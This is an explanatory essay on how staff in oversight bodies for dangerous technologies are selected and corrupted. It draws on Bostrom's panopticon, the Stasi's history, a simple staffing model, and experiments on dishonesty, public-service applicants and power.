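# Who oversees dangerous technologies: the selection and corruption of staff in oversight bodies

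## Why does it matter who works in an oversight body?

Oversight bodies have the legal or practical power to monitor, license, inspect or stop the use of technologies that could do great harm. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, national regulators license reactors, and surveillance agencies look for people planning attacks. Several governments have set up institutes that test advanced AI systems. These bodies act through their staff. An inspector can overlook a violation, and an analyst with access to private messages can read those of a former partner.

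Some proposals go further than today's arrangements and give most of the power to one body or very few people. Choosing the right staff then matters more, because fewer outsiders can correct a bad choice. People often conflate the worry that these posts attract those who will misuse them with the worry that the posts corrupt people who were trustworthy when they arrived.

### Bostrom's panopticon

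In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagined a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the penalty. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people, and police who arrive after the crime would be too late to prevent the destruction. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

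Bostrom illustrates what protection might require with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" round the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in many directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and software classifies what the wearer is doing, down to hand movements and nearby objects. When the software flags something, the feed goes to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name on purpose. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, so covering the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP.

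Bostrom devotes one sentence to the officers' conduct, saying that, to prevent abuse, AI mechanisms and human overseers closely monitor everything the officers do. In a note, he adds a variant in which the system sends an anonymized suspicious feed to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities see the original only if at least ten of them vote for an investigation. He says these details are illustrative, and they don't specify who hires the officers or who watches the overseers.

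He also deliberately says almost nothing about the drawbacks, partly, he says, because readers already know them, and he warns that this doesn't mean the objections are weak. The paper offers one consideration in favour of stronger surveillance and global government, but no overall verdict. He does name the danger that matters most here, which is that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a pernicious ideology or a special interest group ever captured it, the incumbents might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He adds that such a remote institution may be more prone to "political drift away from the public interest".

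Building the system early and keeping it on standby would not remove the risk. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home, used strictly within the law for many years until control passed to people who would turn them on the public out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence. However well the founders choose one another, people they never met will run the system for most of the time it exists. If one in ten staff leaves each year, only about 12% of the founding staff remain after twenty years.

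Abuse of oversight powers could also create more of the people that oversight is meant to stop. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply to Bostrom, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argued that totalitarian rule itself radicalises a significant share of the people who would want to destroy civilisation, and that expanded policing, even if well meant, may radicalise more. He named the effect after a character in a novel by Liu Cixin.

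### Nielsen's question

Most people who recoil from the panopticon have a historical case in mind, usually the Stasi, the secret police of communist East Germany. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) shares the reaction and lists the Stasi, the KGB and the Gulag among the reasons for it. He also notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about the median citizen. Yet Apple, Google, Microsoft and the NSA (the American signals intelligence agency) seem to him to have done relatively little harm to individuals. He does not deny abuses or offer these organisations as a model, but in 2000 he would not have been surprised to hear that abuses by 2023 would be orders of magnitude worse than they turned out to be. He asks why today's data holders seem to do much less harm than the Stasi did, and whether a system could be designed to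 prevent the harm they still do while stopping catastrophic acts.

By 1988, the Stasi had more than 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to the BStU, the German agency that used to keep its files. Deutsche Welle's *Citizen Spies* (2008) puts East Germany's population at 16 million, which means roughly one full-time employee for every 175 inhabitants. According to Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a blog post partly about AI and democracy, authoritarian regimes have throughout history needed a large, obedient bureaucracy to spy on their citizens. That need is a weak safeguard, because a large staff can leak, stall or refuse. Bostrom's design would reduce the need for staff. At the Stasi's ratio, monitoring eight billion people would take some 45 million employees. If software did 99.9% of the work, 45,000 would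 remain, each able to monitor far more people than any Stasi officer could.

The Stasi also selected its full-time staff by strict criteria, above all loyalty to the ruling party and the absence of Western contacts, according to the Bundesarchiv's *The Official Employees of the MfS* (the Ministry for State Security, the Stasi's formal name). Staff received above-average pay and many privileges. Recruiting material was aimed at pupils from the seventh school year, who could start by applying informally to their teacher. Over time the ministry became what the archive calls a "closed company", which preferred to hire the children of its own employees and of others in the security services.

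Several answers to Nielsen's question fit these facts. The staff may differ, since a phone company does not hire for loyalty to a party. Their powers certainly differ, since Apple cannot arrest anyone, and Nielsen grants that it has no power of life and death over him. The Stasi also answered to a party that wanted dissent crushed, whereas a company wants customers. Outside checks might explain part of the gap, although Nielsen thinks that most surveillance regimes operate with little external oversight and often without effective competition. The gap may also be smaller than it looks, because Nielsen's comparison rests on his impression of harms that have come to light, and Germany opened the Stasi's files after reunification while the NSA's remain largely closed.

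Careful hiring could make a powerful oversight body tolerable if its staff determine whether it does harm. But if its powers and masters determine that, decent people would do harm in the Stasi's jobs too. Nielsen has not settled the question. His later essay, *Which Future?* (2026), still treats it as an ongoing project to find out which principles let surveillance provide safety and which lead it into authoritarianism. He rejects reliance on trusted authorities, which he also calls a single point of failure, and hopes for "provably beneficial surveillance", his term for surveillance with the protections built into the design.

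### The ways a body can go wrong

Here, an *unsuitable* official is one inclined to misuse the powers of the post for private, factional or industry ends. Incompetence is a separate fault. A diligent inspector who cannot read a reactor diagram is dangerous, but the remedy is training or a different job.

Self-selection and screening are two of the four processes that determine how many unsuitable people a body contains. *Self-selection* happens because some kinds of people apply and others do not. Friedrich Hayek was concerned with this process when he argued that totalitarian systems draw unscrupulous people to their top posts. *Screening* is the employer's choice among those who apply. Bostrom notes that American laboratories handling dangerous pathogens must assess the suitability of employees who will have access to them, and that federal agencies also vet those employees. Screening can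 also make the problem worse. The Stasi screened rigorously, but it selected for factional loyalty, which a public-minded employer would try to exclude.

*Corruption in post* is a change for the worse in how an official uses the powers of the job, caused by holding the job. It need not involve bribes, and includes the case of an officer who begins by bending a rule in an emergency and ends up ignoring it. *Selective exit* occurs when sound and unsuitable staff leave at different rates. It does harm when conscientious staff resign in protest and the others stay, and does good when a body finds and dismisses its offenders.

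The resulting damage takes different forms. Individuals may misuse their powers for personal ends, as when an analyst looks up a former partner. In mission drift, the body turns powers granted for one danger against other targets, such as using a system built to find bomb-makers to look for tax evaders. In regulatory capture, a regulator's decisions steadily shift towards the interests of the industry it regulates and away from the public interest. In political subordination, the body's findings shift to suit the government that appoints, pays or can dismiss its staff.

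Only individual misuse depends directly on unsuitable people. Entirely honest staff can go along with mission drift, because the orders are lawful and the new targets are real offenders. A minister can suppress a report even when the inspector who wrote it is sound. Better people would help in each case, by objecting or leaking, but hiring can't be expected to solve all of these problems.

### A model with four rates

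A small model shows how the processes combine. It is an illustration, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic and not measured in any real agency. Suppose a body keeps a constant headcount and fills every vacancy at once. Let

- *a* be the share of unsuitable people among new hires (the joint result of self-selection and screening),
- *c* the yearly share of sound staff who turn (corruption in post),
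- *s* the yearly rate at which sound staff leave,
- *d* the yearly rate at which unsuitable staff leave or lose their posts.

Write *q* for the unsuitable share of the whole staff. Each year the unsuitable group gains the sound staff who turn, *c*(1 − *q*), and the unsuitable newcomers, which are a fraction *a* of all vacancies, *a*[*s*(1 − *q*) + *dq*]. It loses *dq*. In the long run gains equal losses, and solving for *q* gives

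*q* = (*c* + *a·s*) / (*c* + *a·s* + *d*(1 − *a*)).

A body of 1,000 people with *a* = 5%, *c* = 1%, and *s* and *d* both 10% settles at 136 unsuitable staff. Each year, about nine of the 864 sound staff become unsuitable, and 100 people leave and are replaced by 100 recruits, five of them unsuitable. These roughly fourteen additions balance the fourteen unsuitable staff who leave. Other rates give the following results.

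| Case | *a* | *c* | *s* | *d* | Long-run unsuitable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 5% | 1% | 10% | 10% | 13.6% |
| Selection alone | 5% | 0 | 10% | 10% | 5.0% |
| Corruption alone | 0 | 1% | 10% | 10% | 9.1% |
| Faster removal | 5% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 3.1% |
| Exodus of sound staff | 5% | 1% | 30% | 10% | 20.8% |

A yearly corruption rate of one in a hundred does more damage than an intake in which one recruit in twenty is unsuitable, because the risk of corruption recurs every year. A sound recruit who faces a 10% yearly chance of leaving and a 1% chance of turning has one chance in eleven of turning before leaving. An exodus does harm because one in twenty of the people who fill the vacancies is unsuitable, and the unsuitable ones stay three times as long as their sound colleagues. Of the changes in the table, faster removal has the largest effect. The ratio of unsuitable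 to sound staff varies inversely with *d*, so removing offenders five times as fast cuts that ratio to a fifth, whatever mixture of causes produced it. But offenders must be detected before they can be removed, and secrecy makes detection harder.

The share of unsuitable staff takes years to reach its long-run level. At the base-case rates, a new body that starts with 5% unsuitable staff has about 8.7% after five years and 10.8% after ten, so its early record will make it look better than it will be in the long run.

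The assumption most likely to fail is that the four rates stay fixed and do not affect one another. The Stasi, for example, tended to hire from its own families. In the extreme case of this practice, each year's recruits would contain the same share of unsuitable people as the existing staff. If *s* and *d* were equal, nothing would then offset corruption in post, and the unsuitable share would keep rising, from 5% to about 30% in thirty years at the base-case rate. It would level off only if unsuitable staff left faster than sound ones.

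If one officer acting alone can do serious damage, the harm depends on whether any officer is unsuitable, not on what share are. Among twenty officers drawn independently from a population in which 5% are unsuitable, the chance of at least one unsuitable officer is 64%. If 13.6% of the population is unsuitable, the chance is 95%. This is a problem for concentrated oversight, because even very good hiring leaves a substantial chance of one bad officer, and safety then depends on what that officer can do unobserved.

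### Why a snapshot of misconduct cannot show the cause

Suppose an inquiry finds that 13.6% of an agency's staff abuse their powers. That figure fits the base case and at least three simpler explanations equally well. The agency may recruit 13.6% unsuitable people and corrupt nobody. It may recruit only suitable people and corrupt about 1.6% of them a year. Or it may recruit 5% unsuitable people, corrupt nobody, and lose its suitable staff three times as fast as the rest. These problems need very different remedies. Stricter vetting, for example, would help in the first case but not in the second.

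Outsiders also learn little from dismissal counts about how many unsuitable people remain in post. In the base case, about fourteen unsuitable people per thousand staff leave each year. When removal is five times as fast, about fifteen leave, even though the unsuitable share of staff is more than three quarters lower.

Length of service is more informative. The table shows what happens to a group of recruits under each of the three stories, with the rates applied continuously through the year.

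| Cause | Unsuitable at hiring | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor intake alone | 13.6% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Corruption in post alone | 0 | 7.6% | 14.6% |
| 5% at intake, then selective exit | 5.0% | 12.5% | 28.0% |

If newcomers to an oversight body are as corrupt as veterans, this suggests that the problem lies in recruitment. If veterans are worse, it could be because the job corrupts people or because the decent ones resign. To tell which, an investigator has to test people when they join and then follow each of them, including those who leave. This is hard in an agency that keeps even its staff list secret.

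## Do these jobs attract unsuitable people?

Some writers have argued that powerful posts fill up with the wrong people even when the founders mean well. The best-known version of this argument is the economist Friedrich Hayek's *Why the Worst Get on Top* (1944), a chapter of *The Road to Serfdom*. Hayek argued against the belief, which he thought many people found consoling, that the Nazi regime was vile because thugs happened to set it up and that decent people could run the same kind of system for the common good.

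### Hayek's premises

Hayek made one argument about a dictator's followers and another about the officials. On followers, he argued that a dictator needs a large group that agrees on nearly everything. He thought educated people disagree too much to form such a group, so its core must be people with simpler tastes and lower moral standards. The dictator enlarges it with docile people who will accept any creed repeated loudly and often enough. A shared enemy then holds everyone together, because people agree on hatred more easily than on a positive programme. This argument doesn't apply to a body that doesn't need a mass movement behind it, such as a nuclear inspectorate, which can hire people who agree on little besides reactor safety.

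The argument about officials reaches further. Its premises are roughly these:

1. The regime has one end that overrides all others, so no general moral rule limits what officials may do for it.
2. That end requires deception, spying, intimidation and cruelty, which officials must carry out as expertly as any other work.
3. People with ordinary moral convictions hesitate to do such things, so readiness to do them becomes a path to promotion.
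4. The senior posts are risky and swallow up private life, and they offer little to an idealist, because the leader alone chooses the ends. The only taste they satisfy is the taste for power.

Hayek concluded that good people would have little reason to seek the top posts, while ruthless people would find special opportunities there. He borrowed a comparison from the American economist Frank Knight, who thought a person who disliked power was about as likely to run such a state as a very tender-hearted person was to become whipping-master on a slave plantation. The argument combines self-selection, since scrupulous people never apply, with screening inside the organisation at every promotion.

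The claim that idealists gain nothing by joining depends on there being a dictator. Somebody who wants to prevent an engineered pandemic has an excellent reason to join a body that inspects laboratories. The claim about dirty work depends on the job. Checking the seals on fuel containers offends nobody's conscience, but Bostrom's freedom officers would spend their days watching strangers, and people who don't mind that would apply more readily than people who do. Oversight bodies can also serve an overriding end, since preventing the destruction of civilisation is about as overriding as an end can be. Hayek himself thought that an emergency need not lead to full totalitarianism, since the war had brought Britain only "a very moderate approach to totalitarianism". Even without a dictator, any office that lets its holder command, search or punish will appeal to people who enjoy doing so.

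Public choice economists later applied the worry to democracies. John Meadowcroft sets out their reasoning in *Why do the worst get on top?*, published by the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), a British think tank that favours free markets. He draws on *The Reason of Rules*, in which Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan compared political power to a monopoly that goes to the highest bidder. The highest bidder is whoever expects to gain most, who is likely to be the person who would exploit the monopoly most ruthlessly. People who want to profit from office have to hold it themselves, so they may be more willing to spend years winning it than people who want good policy. People whose wishes differ most from everyone else's also have the most to gain, because nobody else would give them what they want.

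This reasoning assumes that candidates must spend their own time and effort to get the post, so it applies more strongly to a directorship that people pursue for years than to an inspector's job that takes an afternoon to apply for. It also assumes that public-spirited people don't much mind who wins if they stay out. If they expect a crook to win, their stake is the whole difference between good and bad oversight, which could exceed anything the crook hopes to gain from the post. Neither Hayek nor Meadowcroft offers figures on who applies for which jobs, but economists have since collected some.

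### Who applies, and what an exam does to the pool

The economists Hanna and Wang (2014), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, reduced the choice of career to an inequality. A person applies for a government job when

*k* + *g*(*P*, *C*) > *f*(*A*).

Here *k* is the public wage, which does not depend on ability because governments in India and many other developing countries set pay and promotion largely by length of service. Everything else the job offers is included in *g*. It rises with public spirit, *P*, because some people enjoy serving, and with the propensity to cheat, *C*, because some people can add to their wages through corruption. The private wage, *f*(*A*), rises with ability, *A*. Hanna and Wang assume that cheating pays nothing in the private sector, though they need only assume that it pays less there than in government.

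Suppose the public wage is 20, and that a weak candidate could earn 18 privately and a strong one 30. The weak candidate applies even if *g*, the value of the job to the candidate beyond its wage, is zero. The strong candidate applies only if *g* exceeds 10, and so must be unusually public-spirited, unusually willing to cheat, or both. If the government then picks the most able applicants, it may also be selecting for corruption, because those applicants are a mix of public-spirited and corrupt people, in proportions that depend on how well the job rewards each.

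Exams also take effort, and Indian candidates can spend years preparing for them. Suppose the effort of preparing is equivalent to a loss of 12 for the weak candidate and nothing for the strong one. Both now need a *g* above 10, and the recruiter can't infer honesty from ability. If the weak candidate's loss is 20, they need a *g* above 18, and choosing the ablest applicants lowers corruption, though it may lower public spirit too. In general, screening on ability brings in more of *P*, *C* or both when private pay rises with ability faster than the effort of preparing falls, and less of them when the effort falls faster. Hanna and Wang's appendix to the published *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* adds that a government may avoid the problem altogether if it rewards ability as much as private employers do.

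An oversight body that licenses reactors or tests AI systems needs people who could earn a great deal elsewhere. If it pays ordinary public-sector rates, its most able applicants must have strong reasons other than salary to apply. The pay gap doesn't show whether those reasons are good.

### Dice in Bangalore

Hanna and Wang then measured *C*. In 2012 they asked 669 final-year students from seven universities in Bangalore to each roll a die 42 times in private and write down the results. Students received more money for reporting higher numbers. Nobody could prove that any single report was false, but 42 honest rolls add up to about 147 points on average, and only about one honest person in a hundred would reach 173. About 34% of the students reported scores that high.

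Students who cheated more were more likely to want government jobs. A dice score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 4.2-percentage-point higher probability of preferring a government job. Students above the median score were 6.3 points more likely to want one, though this cruder comparison is only weakly significant. Each student also divided 50 rupees between themselves and a charity, and those who kept more also tended to prefer government jobs. The chance to cheat, rather than public spirit, therefore seems to have attracted students in this sample. Ability made no detectable difference, which suggests that an exam would make the pool neither more nor less honest.

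To test whether the classroom dice task predicts dishonesty at work, Hanna and Wang also gave it to 165 government nurses, paying them in sweets because they could not pay officials in cash. Researchers had recorded the nurses' absences during unannounced visits to their health centres over the previous two years. Absence is a form of fraud here because the nurses were paid regardless and few staff report their absences. Nurses who scored above the median on the dice were about 7.5 percentage points more likely to be absent. Hanna and Wang found no relationship between a nurse's score and the attendance of the doctor at the same centre, so the link does not simply reflect badly run clinics.

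The nurses' results cannot show which came first, though, because the nurses rolled the dice after the attendance checks. Nurses with longer government service had higher scores, but this could be either because the job made them less honest or because honest nurses left sooner. The nurses also cheated much less than the students, with about 9% of them scoring above the level that only 1% of honest people would reach. They may have cheated less because sweets were a less appealing reward, or because cheating at work was awkward.

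### The opposite result in Denmark

*Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar experiment in Denmark, which usually comes first in Transparency International's ranking of perceived freedom from corruption. The 862 participants studied law, economics or political science at the University of Copenhagen, and about 60% of Denmark's administrative state employees have a background in one of these fields or a related one. Each student silently guessed the result of a dice roll, saw the roll on screen, and then reported the guess, repeating this 40 times. Each reported guess that matched the roll earned two kroner, about 33 cents.

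An honest guesser is right one time in six. If someone cheats on a fraction *θ* of the rounds, the expected share of reported successes is 1/6 + (5/6)*θ*, which the researchers turned round to estimate each student's cheat rate:

*θ* = (6/5) × (*Y*/40 − 1/6),

where *Y* is the number of correct guesses that the student reported. Somebody who reports 20 has an estimated cheat rate of 40%, close to the average of 42%. The least corrupt country in the world, then, does not owe its record to unusually honest students. Between 17% and 23% of them cheated practically every time, and 14–17% practically never did.

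The more honest students were more likely to want to work in public service. Those who ranked public administration among their top two of eight kinds of job cheated 36% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Most of the gap came from the very honest. About 53% of the students who virtually never cheated preferred public service, compared with just under 40% of those who cheated about a third of the time and around 35% of those who cheated half the time or more. The stated preferences seem to have been real, since they predicted the jobs taken by the 155 students who had graduated and entered the labour market by the end of 2017. In this group, the link between cheating and actual jobs was about as strong as in the main sample, but the group was too small for the result to be statistically significant.

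Attitudes to money explain part of the pattern. Students who ranked pay among the two most important features of a job cheated more and were 20 percentage points less likely to favour public administration. Students who gave more to charity cheated less and favoured it more. Controlling for these two measures shrinks the 10-point gap by 30%. Graduates in these fields typically start on about 5,000 kroner ($830) less a month in the public sector than in the private sector. The dishonest students were particularly drawn to finance, the best-paid option.

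Barfort and colleagues asked each student to choose between their favourite public job and their favourite private job at nine pay gaps. When the private job paid 20,000 kroner a month more, students who still chose the public job cheated 31% of the time, compared with 43% for those who chose the private one. The two groups' cheating rates converged as public pay rose, and when the public job paid at least 10,000 kroner more, the students who chose it were the more dishonest group. The choices were hypothetical, and the estimates at the largest pay gaps are imprecise because few students picked the lower-paid job. Field experiments on real public pay, in Mexico and elsewhere, have studied effects on ability and public spirit more than on honesty.

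The result conflicts with the common advice to fight corruption by paying officials well, but Barfort and colleagues do not recommend pay cuts in corrupt countries. Good pay can cover officials' basic needs and gives them more to lose if they are fired. Recruiting honest people does not prevent all corruption either. Danish courts have convicted more than ten senior public employees who accepted trips, discounted equipment and other gifts from the IT company Atea.

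### Police applicants in Germany

Students who say they want a job may never apply for it. Friebel, Kosfeld and Thielmann (2016), in *Trust the Police?*, contacted people who had just applied to the police in two German states, Hesse and Rhineland-Palatinate, before the police had tested or interviewed any of them. They compared 459 applicants with 959 final-year pupils from schools in Hesse, all of whom had or expected the same school-leaving qualification.

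In the first game, player A could send player B nothing, €50 or €100. The researchers tripled the money, and B either kept it or split the gains equally. B had no selfish reason to share, so sharing measures trustworthiness. When A sent €50, 82% of the police applicants and 75% of the pupils shared. When A sent €100, 80% of the applicants and 75% of the pupils did. The difference remained after controlling for age, sex, income, attitude to risk and other characteristics.

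In the second game, each participant watched two other people play and could spend part of €160 to reward or punish them. Each euro spent raised or lowered a player's payoff by two euros. The police applicants spent more than the other group, about €41 on average against €36, although they gained nothing from doing so. More of them punished people who kept the money (66% against 61%, a difference of borderline significance), but the two groups hardly differed in how readily they rewarded players. Fewer than 1% of applicants punished people who had behaved well. Much of the extra spending was associated with the applicants' own trustworthiness, and after controlling for this, the difference in spending between the groups was only marginally significant.

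These gaps are modest, and only about 12% of the invited applicants took part, compared with roughly 21% of the pupils. The applicants' invitation came with a letter from the police academy, so some may have behaved a little better than usual, even though the researchers stressed that the academy would never see the results. Averages can also hide the few dangerous individuals who matter most in a very powerful body. Friebel and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that extreme types, such as people drawn to violence, may seek out public-service jobs, and say they cannot rule out such types in their sample.

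### Pay, reputation and self-fulfilling beliefs

The Danish and German results do not fit the strong claim that power always draws the worst people. Barfort and colleagues also mention an experiment with Indonesian students that found no link between interest in public-sector work and bribery in a game. In another, in India, students at a university geared to public service behaved more dishonestly than students elsewhere. Whether these jobs attract more or less honest people seems to depend on the place or the job.

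A job's reputation may affect who applies. If people believe that officials take bribes, the job looks lucrative to cheats and shameful to everyone else, and the people hired then confirm the belief. Barfort and colleagues suggest that the reverse may happen in Denmark, with a reputation for honesty attracting honest recruits. Friebel and colleagues similarly speculate that some police forces are in a high-trust equilibrium and others, perhaps including those in the United States, are in a low-trust one. The American Economic Association, summarising their study, cautioned that results might differ in places like Mexico or Greece, where reports of police corruption are more common.

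Reputation could have a large effect on the staffing model from the previous section if it influences who applies. The base-case rates stay the same, with 1% of sound staff becoming unsuitable each year and 10% of all staff leaving. We assume that 5% of recruits are unsuitable when people think the body is mostly clean, and 40% when people think more than a fifth of its staff are unsuitable. A body that starts clean then settles at 13.6% unsuitable staff, while an otherwise identical body that starts with a bad reputation settles at 45.5%, so both reputations turn out to be accurate. If a false rumour gave the clean body a bad reputation, its unsuitable share would pass a fifth after about two years, making the rumour true.

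The numbers are invented, and nobody has tested the mechanism on job applicants. The Danish experiment did not vary how corrupt the students thought the public sector was, so Barfort and colleagues could not measure the effect of that belief. Pay might also explain the contrast with India. Barfort and colleagues note that in many developing countries struggling with corruption, public employees earn considerably more than comparable private workers. The Danish students' answers suggest that a large enough pay premium for public jobs would reverse the pattern even in Copenhagen. The two explanations call for different remedies, because a government can change pay within a year but needs much longer to change a reputation.

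Germany's experience suggests that reform can change who joins the police. The Nazi state had centralised the police. After the war, Germany split up their functions and handed them to the states, and later reforms stressed legal knowledge and social skills. Applicants in the two states that Friebel and colleagues studied now need a university entrance qualification, and recruits study for a three-year degree. The researchers believe that this education improved selection, though it was only part of a wider cultural change. Their data cover only applicants from 2010 and 2011, so they cannot show how the pool of applicants changed.

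### Dark personalities

Dice games measure petty dishonesty, but some people worry more about the rarer applicants who are malevolent. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, by David Althaus and Tobias Baumann, defines malevolent people as those who score very high on at least some of four traits that psychologists call the dark tetrad. Machiavellianism is manipulating others for one's own ends, with indifference to morality. Narcissism combines an inflated sense of one's importance with a strong need for admiration. Psychopathy involves callousness and a lack of guilt, and sadism is pleasure in other people's pain.

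Althaus and Baumann give two reasons to expect malevolent people in high office. Machiavellian and narcissistic people tend to be obsessed with power or fame, so they try harder to get it, and their traits might help them succeed. Hitler, Stalin and Mao are examples. Althaus and Baumann also cite studies of business, military and political leaders, but conclude only that malevolent people "might even be overrepresented" among them.

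The evidence is thin, as Althaus and Baumann partly acknowledge. Historians and journalists may notice cruelty in leaders who did great harm and overlook it in leaders who did good. Clinicians mostly diagnose people who got into trouble, which the cleverest manipulators avoid. Autocratic politicians score higher on dark traits when experts rate them, but the experts may be biased. Instability and extremist ideology could bring such leaders to power and also cause the atrocities that historians attribute to their characters. Althaus and Baumann also point out that Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew reached the top of rather autocratic systems and enacted relatively beneficial policies, which is hard to reconcile with Hayek's argument in its strictest form. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, only "sometimes" recommends work on the problem and calls its profile of it exploratory.

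However, even a small advantage could matter at the top. Suppose that one entrant in a hundred is malevolent and that, at each promotion, such people are twice as likely to advance as their colleagues. After five promotions they would hold about 24% of the posts at that level, yet testing new recruits would reveal almost no problem. If the advantage lies in competition itself, choosing officials by lot would remove it. Althaus and Baumann note that randomly chosen officials would be exactly as malevolent as the population, and the same applies to Bostrom's variant, in which a hundred random citizens judge each suspicious feed. But a good selection procedure could do better than chance, and a lottery does not select for technical skills such as reading a reactor diagram.

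### From public services to secret agencies

None of these studies covers a secret agency, an international inspectorate or a body with coercive power over the whole world. The volunteers were students and would-be patrol officers, mostly choosing a first job, while the people who run an oversight body have usually been promoted many times.

The experiments measured dishonesty about money, but an official can be unsuitable in other ways. A Stasi recruit who reported every dice roll truthfully could still have informed on neighbours with a clear conscience, and a regulator who never stole could still favour the industry. Neither dice experiment measured the appeal of power itself, which Hayek thought was the main attraction. To include it, the Hanna–Wang inequality would need another term inside *g* for the pleasure of watching and commanding people. That term would be small for a tax clerk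 and possibly large for a freedom officer.

Secrecy weakens the link between an agency's conduct and its reputation. A German school-leaver has seen the police at work and heard what other people think of them. Someone who applies to a secret agency relies on rumours, films and the occasional scandal, so an honest agency may be unable to show applicants its honesty, and a corrupt one may keep a good reputation for years. Secret agencies can partly compensate by vetting applicants far more closely than most employers do, but they can only choose among the people who apply.

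A worldwide body would recruit both in countries like Denmark and in countries like India. A single pay scale might mean a pay cut for a graduate in Copenhagen and a large rise for one in Bangalore, and the Danish findings suggest that the rise would attract less honest applicants. Paying each recruit slightly less than the local private sector would avoid this, but staff would then receive unequal pay for the same work.

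Readiness to punish may not be a virtue in an oversight officer either. Friebel and colleagues treat it as a virtue in police applicants, and it was one in their game, because the players' behaviour was fully visible and an unjust fine cost somebody a few euros. An officer of a concentrated oversight body would often have to act on suspicion before anything had happened, and the person punished might have nowhere to appeal.

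## Does power change people who were suitable when appointed?

The Victorian historian Lord Acton wrote that "Power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely." Unlike Hayek, whose argument was about who reaches powerful posts, Acton was describing how power changes the people who hold it. If he was right, an oversight body could hire only suitable people and still end up with many unsuitable ones.

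Acton's claim is hard to test with the records of real officials, because misconduct recorded at one point in time does not show whether power corrupted them or dishonest people sought the posts. Watching the same people before and after a promotion helps only partly, because employers choose whom to promote, and those people might have changed anyway. Assigning power by lottery avoids this problem. The winners and losers will on average be equally honest at the start, so any later gap in their behaviour must come from the power.

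### Power by lottery

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, ran such a lottery among 478 business students at a Swiss university. They made 162 of them leaders at random and the rest followers, who had no say in anything. Each leader had one follower or three, and three or four ways to split the money, and made a single anonymous decision. By default the leader got 220 points and each follower 190. The leader could leave this alone or change it in these ways:

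| Option | Leader | A lone follower | Each of three followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | −10 | +20 | +20 |
| Antisocial | +50 | −60 | −20 |
| Very antisocial (only with four options) | +150 | −180 | −60 |

The students did not see these labels. In both antisocial options, the followers together lose six points for every five the leader gains, so a greedy leader also reduces the total number of points.

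Leaders with more followers or more options were greedier. Four years later, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, repeated the game at another European university and analysed the choices of 149 leaders. The table gives the share of leaders who took either antisocial option. The Swiss figures are estimates from a statistical model, and the others are calculated directly from the counts.

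| Leader's power | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 follower, 3 options | 39% | 24% |
| 3 followers, 3 options | 61% | 26% |
| 1 follower, 4 options | 59% | 53% |
| 3 followers, 4 options | 78% | 47% |

Extra options again made leaders greedier, but extra followers did not. The effect of options lost statistical significance, however, when Giurge and colleagues added back 14 leaders whose sessions were too small to guarantee anonymity. The researchers suggest that leaders may behave better when they can work out who their followers are.

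Neither experiment shows that power altered anyone's character. The fourth option triples the largest possible gain, and a student who won't take 60 points from somebody to gain 50 might do it to gain 150 without having changed. Extra followers spread the loss, so each loses 20 points instead of 60. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this, and compare it to leaders who raid public funds at a tiny cost to each taxpayer. The lottery does show that people with more discretion make more corrupt decisions. Withdrawing the opportunity would restore good conduct if opportunity is the whole explanation, but not if power has also changed the holder. An experimenter could test this by giving leaders extra power, taking it away, and offering them their original choice again.

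The Swiss team also ran a longer game with 168 leaders. Before anyone knew their role, the researchers asked all participants what a responsible leader should do, and told them the result. About 81% chose the default split, 16% the prosocial one and 3% the antisocial one. Every leader then played five rounds with one follower and three options. For the next five rounds, 72 randomly chosen leaders had two more followers, and for the last five they also had the very antisocial option. The other 96 kept one follower and three options throughout.

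Among leaders who had not endorsed the antisocial choice beforehand, 47% of those without extra power never made it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those with extra power. The result for leaders without extra power is also worrying, because more than half of them broke their own stated standard when they could set one stranger's pay unobserved.

The timing suggests that money mattered more than the number of followers. Among leaders given extra power, the estimated chance of choosing selfishly in all five rounds of a stage was 20% at the start, 25% after they got more followers and 39% after they got the extra option. Only the last rise was clearly significant. For the other leaders, the chance stayed near 14%.

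Participants had completed a personality questionnaire weeks earlier, and those who scored higher on honesty made fewer selfish choices at first. Bendahan and colleagues expected honesty to weaken the effect of power, but found no sign that it did. With so few leaders, they could have missed a modest protective effect, and honest leaders may still end up less selfish than others. Even so, the result suggests a limit to integrity tests. In the staffing model, such a test would lower *a*, the unsuitable share of recruits, but leave *c*, the yearly rate at which sound staff become corrupt, roughly unchanged.

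### Why power makes people bolder

A widely used explanation of how power changes people is the approach–inhibition theory, which the psychologist Dacher Keltner and colleagues proposed in 2003. According to the theory, people who have power focus on rewards, so they notice opportunities, think quickly, feel good and act freely. People who lack power focus on threats, so they notice dangers, think carefully, feel anxious and hold back. For example, an analyst tempted to open an interesting file without permission would think about the file if they felt powerful, and about the disciplinary hearing if they felt powerless.

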